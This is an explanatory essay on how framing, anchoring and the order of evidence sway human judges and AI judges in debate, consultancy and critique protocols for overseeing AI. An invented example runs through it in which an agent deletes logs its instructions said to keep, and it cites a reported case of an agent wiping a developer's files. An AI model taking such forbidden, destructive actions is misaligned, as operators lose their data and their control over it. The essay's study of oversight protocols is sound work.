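# How the first argument or the wording of the question shapes verdicts in AI debate, critique and evaluation

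## What it means for a judge to adopt someone else's framing

A framing is a description of a case that sets what question the judge is deciding, which facts count and what everyone takes for granted. People and AI systems that settle disputes, grade answers or review other AI systems' conduct usually get this description from whoever speaks first or whoever wrote the question. A judge who adopts it and weighs all later evidence within it may reach a verdict that depends on who described the case.

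Suppose an AI agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer by itself) is processing data on a company's server. The disk is 97% full and the job will crash within the hour. The agent deletes 40 of the server's 100 gigabytes of log files, the job finishes, and the agent mentions the deletion in its report. The operator's standing instructions tell the agent to keep logs for ninety days, and many of the deleted files were less than two weeks old. The agent did not delete a cache folder of about the same size, which nobody needed. An overseer has to pass the run or flag it as a violation. This case is invented, but real clean-ups also go wrong. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026), reported on an agent that wiped a developer's data while testing a clean-up script.

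One side asks, "Was the deletion justified by the need for space?" The state of the disk is then the central fact, the rescued job counts in the agent's favor, and the ninety-day instruction is only one of several points against the deletion. The other side asks, "Did the agent remove records it was told to keep?" The instruction and the dates on the files then settle nearly everything, and the full disk is at most an excuse. The cache folder is the best point against the agent under the first question, since room was available elsewhere, but it hardly matters under the second.

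A judge who thinks an hour is too short to hunt through folders can answer yes to the space question and must also answer yes to the records question. The two answers are consistent, but one leads naturally to a pass and the other to a flag.

### Judging work that nobody can check directly

Overseers use judges and protocols because they cannot check some work themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can do. A person can demonstrate the right behaviour for some tasks, but can only recognise it for others. For the hardest tasks, the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a person to find without help.

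An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks a winner. It is cheap to run, and developers can use it for tasks that have no answer key. Examples in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) include summarising a coding agent's long record of actions, doing open-ended research, and weighing trade-offs between values. In that paper's training set-up, the judge votes eight times on each answer and the share of favourable votes becomes the reward used to train the model, so if the framing influences the votes, it also influences the reward.

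In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, which is zero-sum, both systems see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Even if it is, an opponent may not be able to refute a slanted framing as readily as a false statement. Neither debater writes the question in this game, so a framing can come from the person who wrote it as well as from the debaters' speeches. In some versions debate is simultaneous, so each debater writes a turn without seeing the other's turn in that round, while in sequential debate the second debater sees the first debater's turn before replying.

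Consultancy has one AI system argue for one answer, and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a comparison for debate. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so that the judge could not simply trust it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this position. For example, an operator who asks an agent why the logs are gone, and is told that the disk was full, has only the agent's framing to work with.

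In critique, a second system or person looks for faults in an answer already given, and the judge reads both the answer and the critique. The question and the answer are set before the critic begins. The critic can dispute every claim in the agent's defence, such as the claim that the disk had two hours left, without challenging the assumption that the judge should be deciding a question about disk space.

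Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compare debate and consultancy with direct question-answering, in which the judge answers alone but still works from a question someone else worded. So far, debate and related protocols are used mostly in research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production.

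### A definition of framing capture

Framing capture is a verdict that depends on whose framing the judge received, although the evidence and the decision at stake are the same. Write $E$ for the evidence, $D$ for the decision with its options, and $F_{\text{space}}$ and $F_{\text{records}}$ for the two sides' framings. Capture occurs when

$$P(\text{flag} \mid E, D, F_{\text{space}}) \neq P(\text{flag} \mid E, D, F_{\text{records}}).$$

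For the log files, $E$ is the agent's command history, its instructions and the disk readings, all in the same order both times. $D$ is the choice between pass and flag. Only the question at the top of the page changes. If the judge flags the run 30 times out of 100 under the space question and 75 times out of 100 under the records question, the change in framing has raised the chance of a flag by 45 percentage points.

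The definition compares chances because a language model can return different verdicts on the same text. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) separates framing effects, which push answers in a particular direction, from general sensitivity to prompts, which only makes answers unstable. A judge that flags a text half the time under either question is unreliable, but it hasn't adopted either question's framing.

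It is hard to vary the framing while holding the evidence fixed. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that debaters confined to correct claims still choose which of them to present, how to frame them and in what order. This section concerns only the choice of framing. If the agent's defender leaves out the ninety-day instruction and the judge never learns of it, a lenient verdict comes from missing evidence. Real openings tend to mix framing with the selection of evidence. In the detective-story debates that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, each side opens with true facts that favour it and offers no interpretation. A clean test of framing would give the judge both sets of facts every time.

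The decision being made, which is whether the run passes, also has to stay the same. A judge who answers "yes" to both the space question and the records question has not shown capture, and neither has one who answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, because the two questions are different.

The nearest published definition comes from *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics. It defines a framing effect as a change in a model's responses when the framing changes but the evidence and the fact it establishes stay the same. This definition suits tasks with a correct answer. No single fact determines whether the log-file run deserves a pass, so the definition of framing capture holds fixed the decision to be made instead of a fact. A case of framing capture therefore does not by itself prove that the judge made a mistake.

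The definition also doesn't cover the judge's thoughts. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication, the words and emphasis a speaker uses, from frames in thought, a person's own understanding of what matters in a situation. If a judge repeated the space question throughout its written reasons but flagged the run just as often as it would have otherwise, it would have borrowed the language without being captured.

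### Effects that look similar

Several other effects can change a verdict without any change in the facts. They make different predictions about the log files.

| Effect | What moves the verdict | Prediction for the log-file case |
|---|---|---|
| Framing capture | Whose framing the judge received | Flags become more or less frequent when the records question replaces the space question, with everything else in place |
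| Anchoring | An initial value, usually a number | An opening claim that the loss will cost 200 hours of work pulls the judge's own estimate towards 200, under either question |
| Primacy effect | What comes first | The disk readings count for more on the first page than on the last |
| Recency effect | What comes last | The disk readings count for more on the last page than on the first |
| Position bias | The place of an answer or argument in the text | "Pass" wins more often as option A than as option B, whatever the arguments |
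| Deference to a user's opinion | The stated view of the person asking | Flags become rarer when the user adds "I think the agent did well" to an unchanged question |
| Prior belief | What the judge thought beforehand | A judge who distrusts agents flags more often under both questions |

The literature uses "anchoring" more loosely than this. Liu and colleagues define it as a pull towards initially presented values or information, and they include the early hypothesis or framing that dominates a legal case. By that definition, capture by an opening speaker would be a kind of anchoring. The narrower, numerical sense is more useful here because numbers sit on a scale, so we can check whether a high anchor produces a high estimate. The space question contains no comparable value and need not make the judge overestimate how full the disk was.

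Primacy is the hardest effect to distinguish from capture, because in an ordinary debate the judge reads the opening speaker's framing first. Two manipulations can separate them. An order swap shows the judge the same material with the two sides in reverse order. A framing swap presents the same evidence under the other side's statement of the question. If the verdict changes under a framing swap while the order stays the same, that is capture. The closing speaker can also capture the verdict, if a judge with a strong recency effect adopts that speaker's framing.

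Researchers often use order swaps to cancel position bias. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) swap the debaters' arguments within each round. This is good practice, but it doesn't correct for a slanted question, because the judge answers the same question in both orders. A judge could show no position bias in such a check and still pass the agent only because the question was about disk space.

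Sycophancy, the literature's term for deference to a user's opinion, is social. Kim and colleagues separate it from framing because a framed question can mislead a model that is under no pressure to please anyone, when the model reasons from an assumption built into the wording. One message can involve both, since a user who thinks the agent did well is quite likely to ask the space question. Attributing the same question to a stranger with no stake in the case would remove much of the reason to defer but leave the framing unchanged.

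A judge's prior belief shifts their verdicts in the same direction under both framings, whereas capture makes their verdicts differ between framings. Carro and colleagues measure prior belief directly by having each judge pick an answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before the debate. A strong enough belief can hide capture altogether. A judge already certain that the agent broke the rules will flag the run under either question, but the framing might easily sway the same judge on a case where they are not certain.

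### Three ways to change a question

Two wordings of a question are equivalent when the answer to one logically determines the answer to the other. For example, answering yes to "Did the agent delete any log less than ninety days old?" means answering no to "Did the agent leave every log less than ninety days old in place?" Kim and colleagues build such pairs by negation. They ask a model about one person's request for legal help, using both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", so that the right answer flips while the named topic stays the same. Framing research often uses proportions instead. Brugman's *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of two-thirds winning and one-third losing. If a judge flags the agent's run under one wording and passes it under the other, an observer can tell that the judge is inconsistent without knowing which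 verdict was right.

In issue framing, the possible questions are not equivalent, but each could be used to decide the same case. The space question and the records question are an example. Druckman calls the corresponding effect in politics emphasis framing. A candidate who keeps talking about the economy may lead voters to compare the candidates on the economy, and so to prefer whoever is stronger on it. Voters who do this have not contradicted themselves. Similarly, if a judge passes a case under the space question and flags it under the records question, the verdict depends on the framing, but calling either verdict wrong requires a further premise, such as a company rule that ranks record-keeping above finishing jobs on time.

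A presupposition is something a question takes as true without asserting it. The standard test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), is whether the assumption survives when the sentence becomes a denial or a question. "It's the knave that stole the tarts", "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" all assume that somebody stole the tarts. The space question contains a mild presupposition, since "the need for space" assumes that there was a need. "Was it the need for space that justified the deletion?" contains a much stronger one, that something justified the deletion. A judge who answers with a plain no rejects the need for space as the justification but doesn't challenge the assumption that there was one.

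The judge can still refuse the assumption by replying that the deletion needed no justification, because the cache folder was there to be cleared. But listeners often accept a speaker's assumption as known, which linguists call accommodation. This does no harm if the assumption is true, but a false one gives the judge a mistaken fact to reason from. If the assumption is the point in dispute, a judge who accommodates it has accepted the speaker's side before reading any evidence. Both equivalent rewordings and issue framings can contain presuppositions, so a changed verdict has to be traced to its cause before anyone calls it a mistake. The change is plainly an error only when the rewording is equivalent, and even that rule has an exception.

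### When following the framing is reasonable

A judge can be captured by a framing and still reach the correct verdict. Suppose the company's written policy does rank record-keeping above finishing jobs on time. The records question is then the right one, and a judge that adopts it from the side that raised it has done well. Giving the same judge the space question instead would show whether it was captured. If it consults the policy, sets that question aside and still flags the run, its verdict never depended on the framing. If it passes the run, it was captured all along, and it flagged the run correctly the first time only because the right party supplied the question.

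In a harder version of the case, there is no written policy. The judge sees the merit of the records question as soon as someone states it, but would never have thought of it alone. Its verdict changes with the framing, so it counts as captured under the definition, although it may have reasoned well and responded to the framing as it would to a good argument. Druckman, reviewing research on political opinion, concludes that people mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned manner, with isolated lapses. Some apparent manipulation is probably innocent in this way. It seems best to still classify the judge as captured, but not to blame it. An overseer can also test whether the judge merely failed to think of the other question by showing it both questions every time and varying only which one appears at the top as the question to answer. If the verdict still follows the heading, the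 judge's being unaware of the alternative can't be the explanation.

The exception for equivalent rewordings comes from Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Speakers do not choose among logically equivalent sentences at random, they argue, so the choice itself can carry information. Let a speaker have two wordings, "A" and "B", and let $C$ be some background condition that matters to the decision. If the speaker is more likely to say "A" when $C$ holds,

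$$P(\text{“A”} \mid C) > P(\text{“A”} \mid \text{not } C),$$

then by Bayes' rule a listener should find $C$ more probable after hearing "A" than after hearing "B".

"The agent deleted 40% of the logs" and "the agent kept 60% of the logs" describe the same outcome, but an operator's choice between them can carry information. Suppose operators write "deleted" 80% of the time when they have found serious damage and 30% of the time when they have found none, and the prior probability of serious damage is 50%. A judge who reads "deleted" should then put the chance of serious damage at $0.8/(0.8+0.3)$, or about 73%, and a judge who reads "kept" should put it at $0.2/(0.2+0.7)$, or about 22%, so a judge who flags more readily after "deleted" is using evidence. Sher and McKenzie therefore replace logical equivalence with information equivalence, which requires two descriptions to lead to the same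 decision only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to that decision.

Framing capture needs the same amendment. The evidence $E$ has to include whatever the judge can infer from this speaker's choice of words, so $E$ stays fixed only if that inference does. This matters less in a debate with assigned sides than in an operator's own report. The agent's defender would say "kept 60%" whether the damage was serious or trivial, so the two probabilities in the inequality are nearly equal and the judge can infer almost nothing about the server from the wording. The probabilities may not be exactly equal, since a defender might avoid a phrase that an opponent could easily use against it.

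## When the first thing the judge sees is a number

Anchoring is the best-measured case of an initial input shifting a judgment. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of similar effects in court, describes the best-known experiment on it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the difference.

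### Why a number pulls an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number, move in the direction they think is right, and stop too soon. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so the group with the larger partial product guessed higher.

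This account explains plausible anchors less well. Someone who finds the number acceptable has no reason to adjust, as Englich points out, yet plausible anchors still pull estimates toward them. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, a more recent paper, goes further and reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor.

The main alternative is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Suppose someone asks a judge whether a rapist should get more or less than five years. The judge considers whether five years could be right and recalls facts that would support it, such as the defendant's use of force. Those facts are still fresh when the judge chooses a sentence. Englich and two colleagues had legal professionals throw dice to set a prosecutor's demand, then sort words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Participants sorted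 the incriminating words much faster after a high demand than after a low one. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the recalled facts determined the sentence. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* cites Harris and colleagues (2019), who failed to replicate a key result of the theory.

The anchor may instead change only how people use the response scale. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, researchers who have run anchoring experiments on judges give the example that $150 seems too low an estimate to someone who has just considered whether the average textbook costs more than $7,000, although that person has learned nothing about textbooks. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, conclude that the evidence favours neither selective recall nor this "scale distortion" account. Which account is right affects how much we can learn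 about framing from anchoring, because only selective recall changes which facts the judge considers.

### Sentencing after a random demand

German researchers have run most of the anchoring experiments on criminal sentences. Englich and Mussweiler describe their 2001 study in a later chapter, *Anchoring effect*. Trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average read a rape case and a computer science student's sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the 34-month demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer than the others did.

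A judge might still suppose that the student had some reason for the number. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, removed that possibility in stages. They gave judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, the case of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions explained that this number was random. Participants first marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. The averages were about four months after the low demand and six after the high one, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*

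Some participants may not have believed the instructions, so in the next experiment participants produced the number themselves. Junior lawyers with some courtroom experience threw a pair of dice and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine. Of the lawyers, 79% later said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but those who threw a nine had given longer sentences than those who threw a three.

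In the wheel-of-fortune, student and random-demand experiments, the judgments differed by about a third as much as the anchors did. For example, a six-month gap between the demands produced a two-month gap between the sentences. The similarity across the three experiments may be a coincidence, but the size of the effect is a useful comparison for AI judges.

These experiments were small, with 39 participants in the random-demand study and 52 in the dice study, and the confidence interval for the first almost reaches zero. But the effect has consistently gone in the same direction. Experienced criminal judges were more confident in their sentences than inexperienced ones, but their sentences shifted just as much. The prosecutor's number even pulls the defence lawyer's request towards it. In another experiment that Englich reviews, researchers gave judges either the three strongest or the three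 weakest defence arguments from a set. The judges could tell which arguments were strong, but the prosecutor's demand affected their sentences and the strength of the arguments did not.

In court records, too, judges give longer sentences when prosecutors demand longer ones. This evidence is weaker, because prosecutors presumably also demand more when the crime is worse.

### Sitting judges and the wider legal evidence

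Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested federal judges in the United States on a damages case. The plaintiff had clearly lost far more than $75,000, the minimum for the case to be in federal court. Some judges simply set the damages. Others first ruled on a meritless motion to dismiss the case for falling below the minimum. According to the legal news site Above the Law, the 66 judges who saw no motion awarded $1.25 million on average, and the 50 who had ruled on it awarded $882,000, or 29% less.

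This experiment is more realistic than throwing dice but rules out fewer explanations. A judge could reason that a competent lawyer would file such a motion only if the damages were fairly modest, and so lower the award. A street address gives judges no such reason, yet *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that one influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges.

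Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 legal studies covering 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them judges, lawyers or law students. They express effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The effect was $d = 0.58$ in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and $d = 0.91$ in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results more readily than null ones lowered these figures to 0.40 and 0.62. Legal professionals moved slightly less than laypeople in both kinds of study, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anchors unrelated to the case had nearly as large an effect as informative ones.

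The average includes some very weak results, so it isn't a reliable forecast for any particular courtroom. Franck and colleagues studied international arbitrators and found an effect of 1.75 in one experiment, but only 0.03 when they compared high and low anchors in a second. Two of Decker's three comparisons with a control group gave effects of around 0.1.

Outside the law, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes and finds a large average effect that survives correction for publication bias. It also finds that the effect is smaller or absent when a number is merely present and people aren't asked to compare it with anything, which makes the street-address result somewhat surprising. Anchoring also looks less dependable when people state what they would pay or accept for something. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) reviewed 53 such studies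 and note that the later ones found weaker and less consistent effects than the early ones.

### An earlier score in an AI judge's prompt

An AI judge may also see an earlier judge's score, because the score can stay in the prompt when a system sends an answer back for revision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the earlier score changes the next one. Eight language models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. There were five texts each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Another model had written them to be competent but not exceptional.

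Each text stayed the same across three conditions:

- **No history.** The judge saw the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- **Revision note.** The prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- **Prior score.** The prompt gave the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score. The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99 but presented it as genuine.

The paper calls the second condition framing, though the revision note is closer to extra information because it leaves the judge's question unchanged. The researchers repeated every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. This produced 192,000 evaluations, and 185,271 of them returned a usable score.

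The table compares the prior-score condition with the no-history condition. The last column shows the change in the share of answers that reached the pass mark.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
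| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, though two of the drops were tiny. Model size did not predict how much scores changed, since the middle-sized Llama model's changed least. The two increases in pass rate are small enough to be noise. Gemma's scores fell far less than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its pass rate fell more, which can happen when many scores are close to the pass mark.

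Factual answers lost 0.34 points on average, summaries 0.32 and creative writing 0.28, but code reviews lost only 0.05. The experiment didn't test why, though code may give a judge firmer things to check. Each category also had only five texts, and running each text thousands of times makes its average precise without enlarging the sample. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

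The judges may have moved towards the number, or they may just have become harsher on learning that an earlier version had failed. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so both explanations predict lower ratings. The evidence is mixed even for one model, GPT-4.1. On one piece of creative writing, it averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The first digit of its rating switched from a probable 5 to an almost certain 4, and it made hardly any difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, in which a prior score lowers the rating but its value hardly matters. However, the first digit can't distinguish a 4.2 from a 4.8. On a summary where they tracked the full rating, GPT-4.1 gave about 0.27 points more for each extra point of prior score, which is close to the one-third pull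 in the human experiments.

The judges had more reason to rely on the prior scores than the lawyers had to rely on the dice. Nobody told the judges that the scores were random, and a real earlier score is normally some evidence about quality. The experiment shows that the second rating depends on the first, but not that the models would follow a number they had been told was meaningless.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then ran a test closer to a real deployment, using 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing campaigns, each labelled by a human as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 re-examined those messages without any history, it corrected 21.6%, but when the prompt included the old wrong label, it corrected only 11.3%. On the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers inserted a wrong label,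 and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the inserted label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without history.

### Reasoning steps and warnings

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they told the model to analyse each scoring criterion separately before giving a score. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. Neither remedy worked on the single summary they used for the numerical test.

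| Prompt | Score with no history | Score with a prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

With the warning, the rating no longer depended on whether the prior score was high or low, but it still fell by about as much as before. The warning raised scores in both conditions. This lifted the average in the prior-score column above the pass mark, so an evaluator who looked only at that column might wrongly think that the warning had helped.

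The marketing messages gave a more hopeful result. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the label was inserted, although the interval allows for a loss of up to 5 points. Only 7 of 163 correct answers switched to the wrong label, compared with 20 of 149 with step-by-step analysis. But on the classifier's 222 original mistakes, the old label still had a clear effect despite the warning, lowering the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt where possible, which seems right. They also advise testing any remedy on the particular model and task.

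### Why anchoring does not establish framing capture

Suppose an overseer has to rate the agent that deleted the log files, and the prompt says that an earlier overseer gave the run 2 out of 5. That number may lower the new rating whether the question is about disk space or about records. Write $R(q, a)$ for the average rating when the judge answers question $q$ after seeing number $a$. An anchoring experiment measures

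$$R(q, a_{\text{high}}) - R(q, a_{\text{low}}),$$

with the same question throughout. Framing capture, on a rating scale, would appear as a difference

$$R(q_{\text{space}}, a) - R(q_{\text{records}}, a),$$

with the same number, or none, throughout. Either difference can be large while the other is zero. A number moves the judge's estimate along a scale, but a framing changes which scale the judge uses: how badly the agent needed space, or how seriously it broke its instructions.

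Selective recall is the best reason to think that the two effects are related. If a high demand brings incriminating facts to mind, the number has changed which facts influence the judge, as a framing does. Englich cites experiments on damages in which a larger request also raised the judged probability that the defendant had caused the injury, which is hard to explain as only a change in how jurors use a dollar scale. But Bystranowski and colleagues cite one of the same papers, by Chapman and Bornstein, as evidence that larger requests don't change the perceived severity of the harm. The comparisons their meta-analysis takes from that paper involve only 11 to 14 people each. Even if selective recall is the correct explanation, the judge in these experiments is still answering the question that the court set.

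The marketing messages show that an earlier verdict can sway a judge even without a numerical scale, but the question stayed the same there too. The recommended remedy of deleting the old score from the prompt doesn't work for the wording of the question, because the judge always needs some question to answer.

The dice method might also work for testing question wording. A judge could roll dice to decide whether the space question or the records question goes at the top of the page, and would then know that the wording held no hint about the server. If the verdicts still varied with the question, while the evidence and the choice between passing and flagging stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of framing capture.

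## Order of evidence in legal judgment

Legal systems differ on who should speak last. In closing arguments in American federal criminal trials, the prosecution goes first, the defence answers, and the prosecution then replies. German law gives the last word to the defendant. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) traces the German rule to an intuition that whatever judges hear last influences them most.

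Neither rule would matter to a perfectly consistent judge. By the laws of probability, the chance of guilt $G$ after two pieces of evidence does not depend on which piece came first:

$$P(G \mid e_1, e_2) = P(G \mid e_2, e_1).$$

The order of presentation can sway real judges toward either what they hear first or what they hear last. A side seems to gain by giving a full account of the case early, but evidence usually has more influence when it comes late.

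### Three models of how judges combine evidence

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the story model, in which jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and why. They learn from the judge's instructions which verdicts are possible, then pick the one that best matches their story. They trust a story more if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent, and no other story is plausible.

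Under this model, which side goes first should matter little, because jurors fit everything together at the end. It does matter whether the evidence arrives in an order that makes a story easy to build. *Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 1988 experiment in which Pennington and Hastie tested this. Most participants convicted when the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and most acquitted when the defence's evidence was, although the evidence as a whole was the same.

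The legal scholar Dan Simon and his colleagues developed the theory of coherence-based reasoning, in which evidence and conclusions influence each other. After a judge reads some evidence and forms a tentative conclusion, the judge rates items that support it as stronger and items that conflict with it as weaker. These new ratings strengthen the conclusion, and the process repeats until little conflict remains. For example, an overseer who has begun to think that the agent was right to delete the log files may start to read the ninety-day instruction as a default rather than a rule.

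*Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) reports a study in which Simon had people rate pieces of evidence in isolation and then rate nearly identical pieces as part of a complex case. The second ratings shifted considerably towards each person's verdict. Participants did not notice the shift and tended to misremember their first ratings as matching their later ones.

This theory is often taken to predict primacy, since an early conclusion would influence how the judge interprets everything after it. Engel and colleagues point out that it could also produce recency, since the judge's attention is on the latest evidence and the extra weight this gives it could tip the whole set of ratings the other way. The theory predicts that ratings will shift towards the verdict more firmly than it predicts the order effect.

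In Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, the judge keeps a running estimate and moves it after each new item. Evidence against a belief does more damage when the belief is strong, and evidence for it does more good when the belief is weak. Let $b$ be the current probability of guilt and $s$ the strength of the new item, from 0 to 1. A simple rule of this kind is

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + s(1-b) \ \text{ for incriminating evidence}, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b - sb \ \text{ for exonerating evidence}.$$

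Suppose the judge starts with an estimated probability of guilt of 0.5 and reads one incriminating and one exonerating item, both with strength 0.5. If the incriminating item comes first, the estimate rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the exonerating item comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. In both cases, the item read last has the larger effect.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency for judges who update step by step. For judges who give one answer at the end, it predicts primacy if the task is short and simple. In complex tasks such as legal cases, they expected recency even when people answer only at the end, because a judge with too much to remember updates item by item anyway.

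### Opening statements

An opening statement is the closest thing in court to a framing. Before any witness appears, a lawyer tells the jurors what the case is about and how the evidence will bear on it. Weld and Danzig studied the effect in civil cases in 1940. According to The Jury Expert's *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011), they found that the plaintiff's opening gave jurors a framework for believing the defendant liable, much as a witness would have. Jurors decided early in the trial, and later testimony only changed how sure they were.

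Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) gave mock jurors the same criminal trial with different opening statements. Each side's opening was either brief or extensive, and an extensive one previewed the evidence and explained how it would support that side. Spottswood describes which way the jurors leaned:

| | Brief defence opening | Extensive defence opening |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief prosecution opening** | Conviction | Acquittal |
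| **Extensive prosecution opening** | Conviction | Conviction |

The jurors seem to have adopted the first substantial account they heard. When both sides opened at length, the prosecution, which spoke first, had the advantage. When only the prosecution's opening was brief, the defence could supply that account and gain the advantage. When both openings were brief, the first strong prosecution witness supplied it.

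Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985) studied the timing of the defence's opening statement. Engel and colleagues report that the defence did better by giving it early, ideally even before the prosecution's. The advantage of opening early is therefore not limited to the prosecution, which normally goes first.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of framing. An extensive opening tells jurors how to see the case, but it also lets them hear the main facts twice, and its length may suggest that the side has a lot to say. The experiments varied the opening's length and timing, not the question each side wanted the jury to decide. The results are still a reason to worry about who writes the first description of a case, and Spottswood would give that job to a neutral third party.

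*Witnesses and Their Testimony* (Pennington, 1982) also found primacy, this time for evidence, although earlier experiments had found recency. The experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony. This Pennington is not the story model's co-author.

Spottswood attributes this to the judge in this experiment summing up the evidence before the jurors gave their verdicts. In one memory experiment, people who had just seen a list of words recalled more than 90% of the last ones, about 65% of the first ones and 40% of those in the middle. In others, a distraction of ten to thirty seconds removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first. A pause before the verdict might likewise remove the last witness's advantage. Real juries get such a pause, so primacy may be more common in court than in the laboratory. But of the seven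 experiments Spottswood compares, only Pennington's clearly included such a pause, so the explanation is largely untested.

### Evidence that comes last

Most experiments that vary only the order of the evidence find a recency effect, meaning that later evidence has more influence. In the two experiments by Engel and colleagues, a company accuses an employee of stealing money from its safe. Mock jurors read twelve pieces of information on a screen and could not go back to reread any. The researchers designed the case so that a formal calculation put the probability of guilt above 99.9%, though the mock jurors were far less sure.

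The first experiment had 221 participants. Some read all the incriminating evidence before the exonerating evidence, and others read the two kinds mixed together. Among people who gave no opinion until the end, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was about 52% when the incriminating evidence came first and 64% when the evidence was mixed. Verdicts differed in the same direction, but by too little to rule out chance.

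The second experiment, with 332 participants, added a group that read the exonerating evidence first. Compared with the mixed order, putting the incriminating evidence first lowered the conviction rate by roughly 10 percentage points, and putting the exonerating evidence first raised it by almost 15. The difference between these two orders was far too large to be due to chance.

Engel and colleagues also asked about half the participants, midway through, which verdict they were leaning towards. If early conclusions colour later evidence, then stating one should push people towards primacy. It made no reliable difference. Among people who stated a leaning in the second experiment, the fitted results look like this:

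| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilty midway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 58% |

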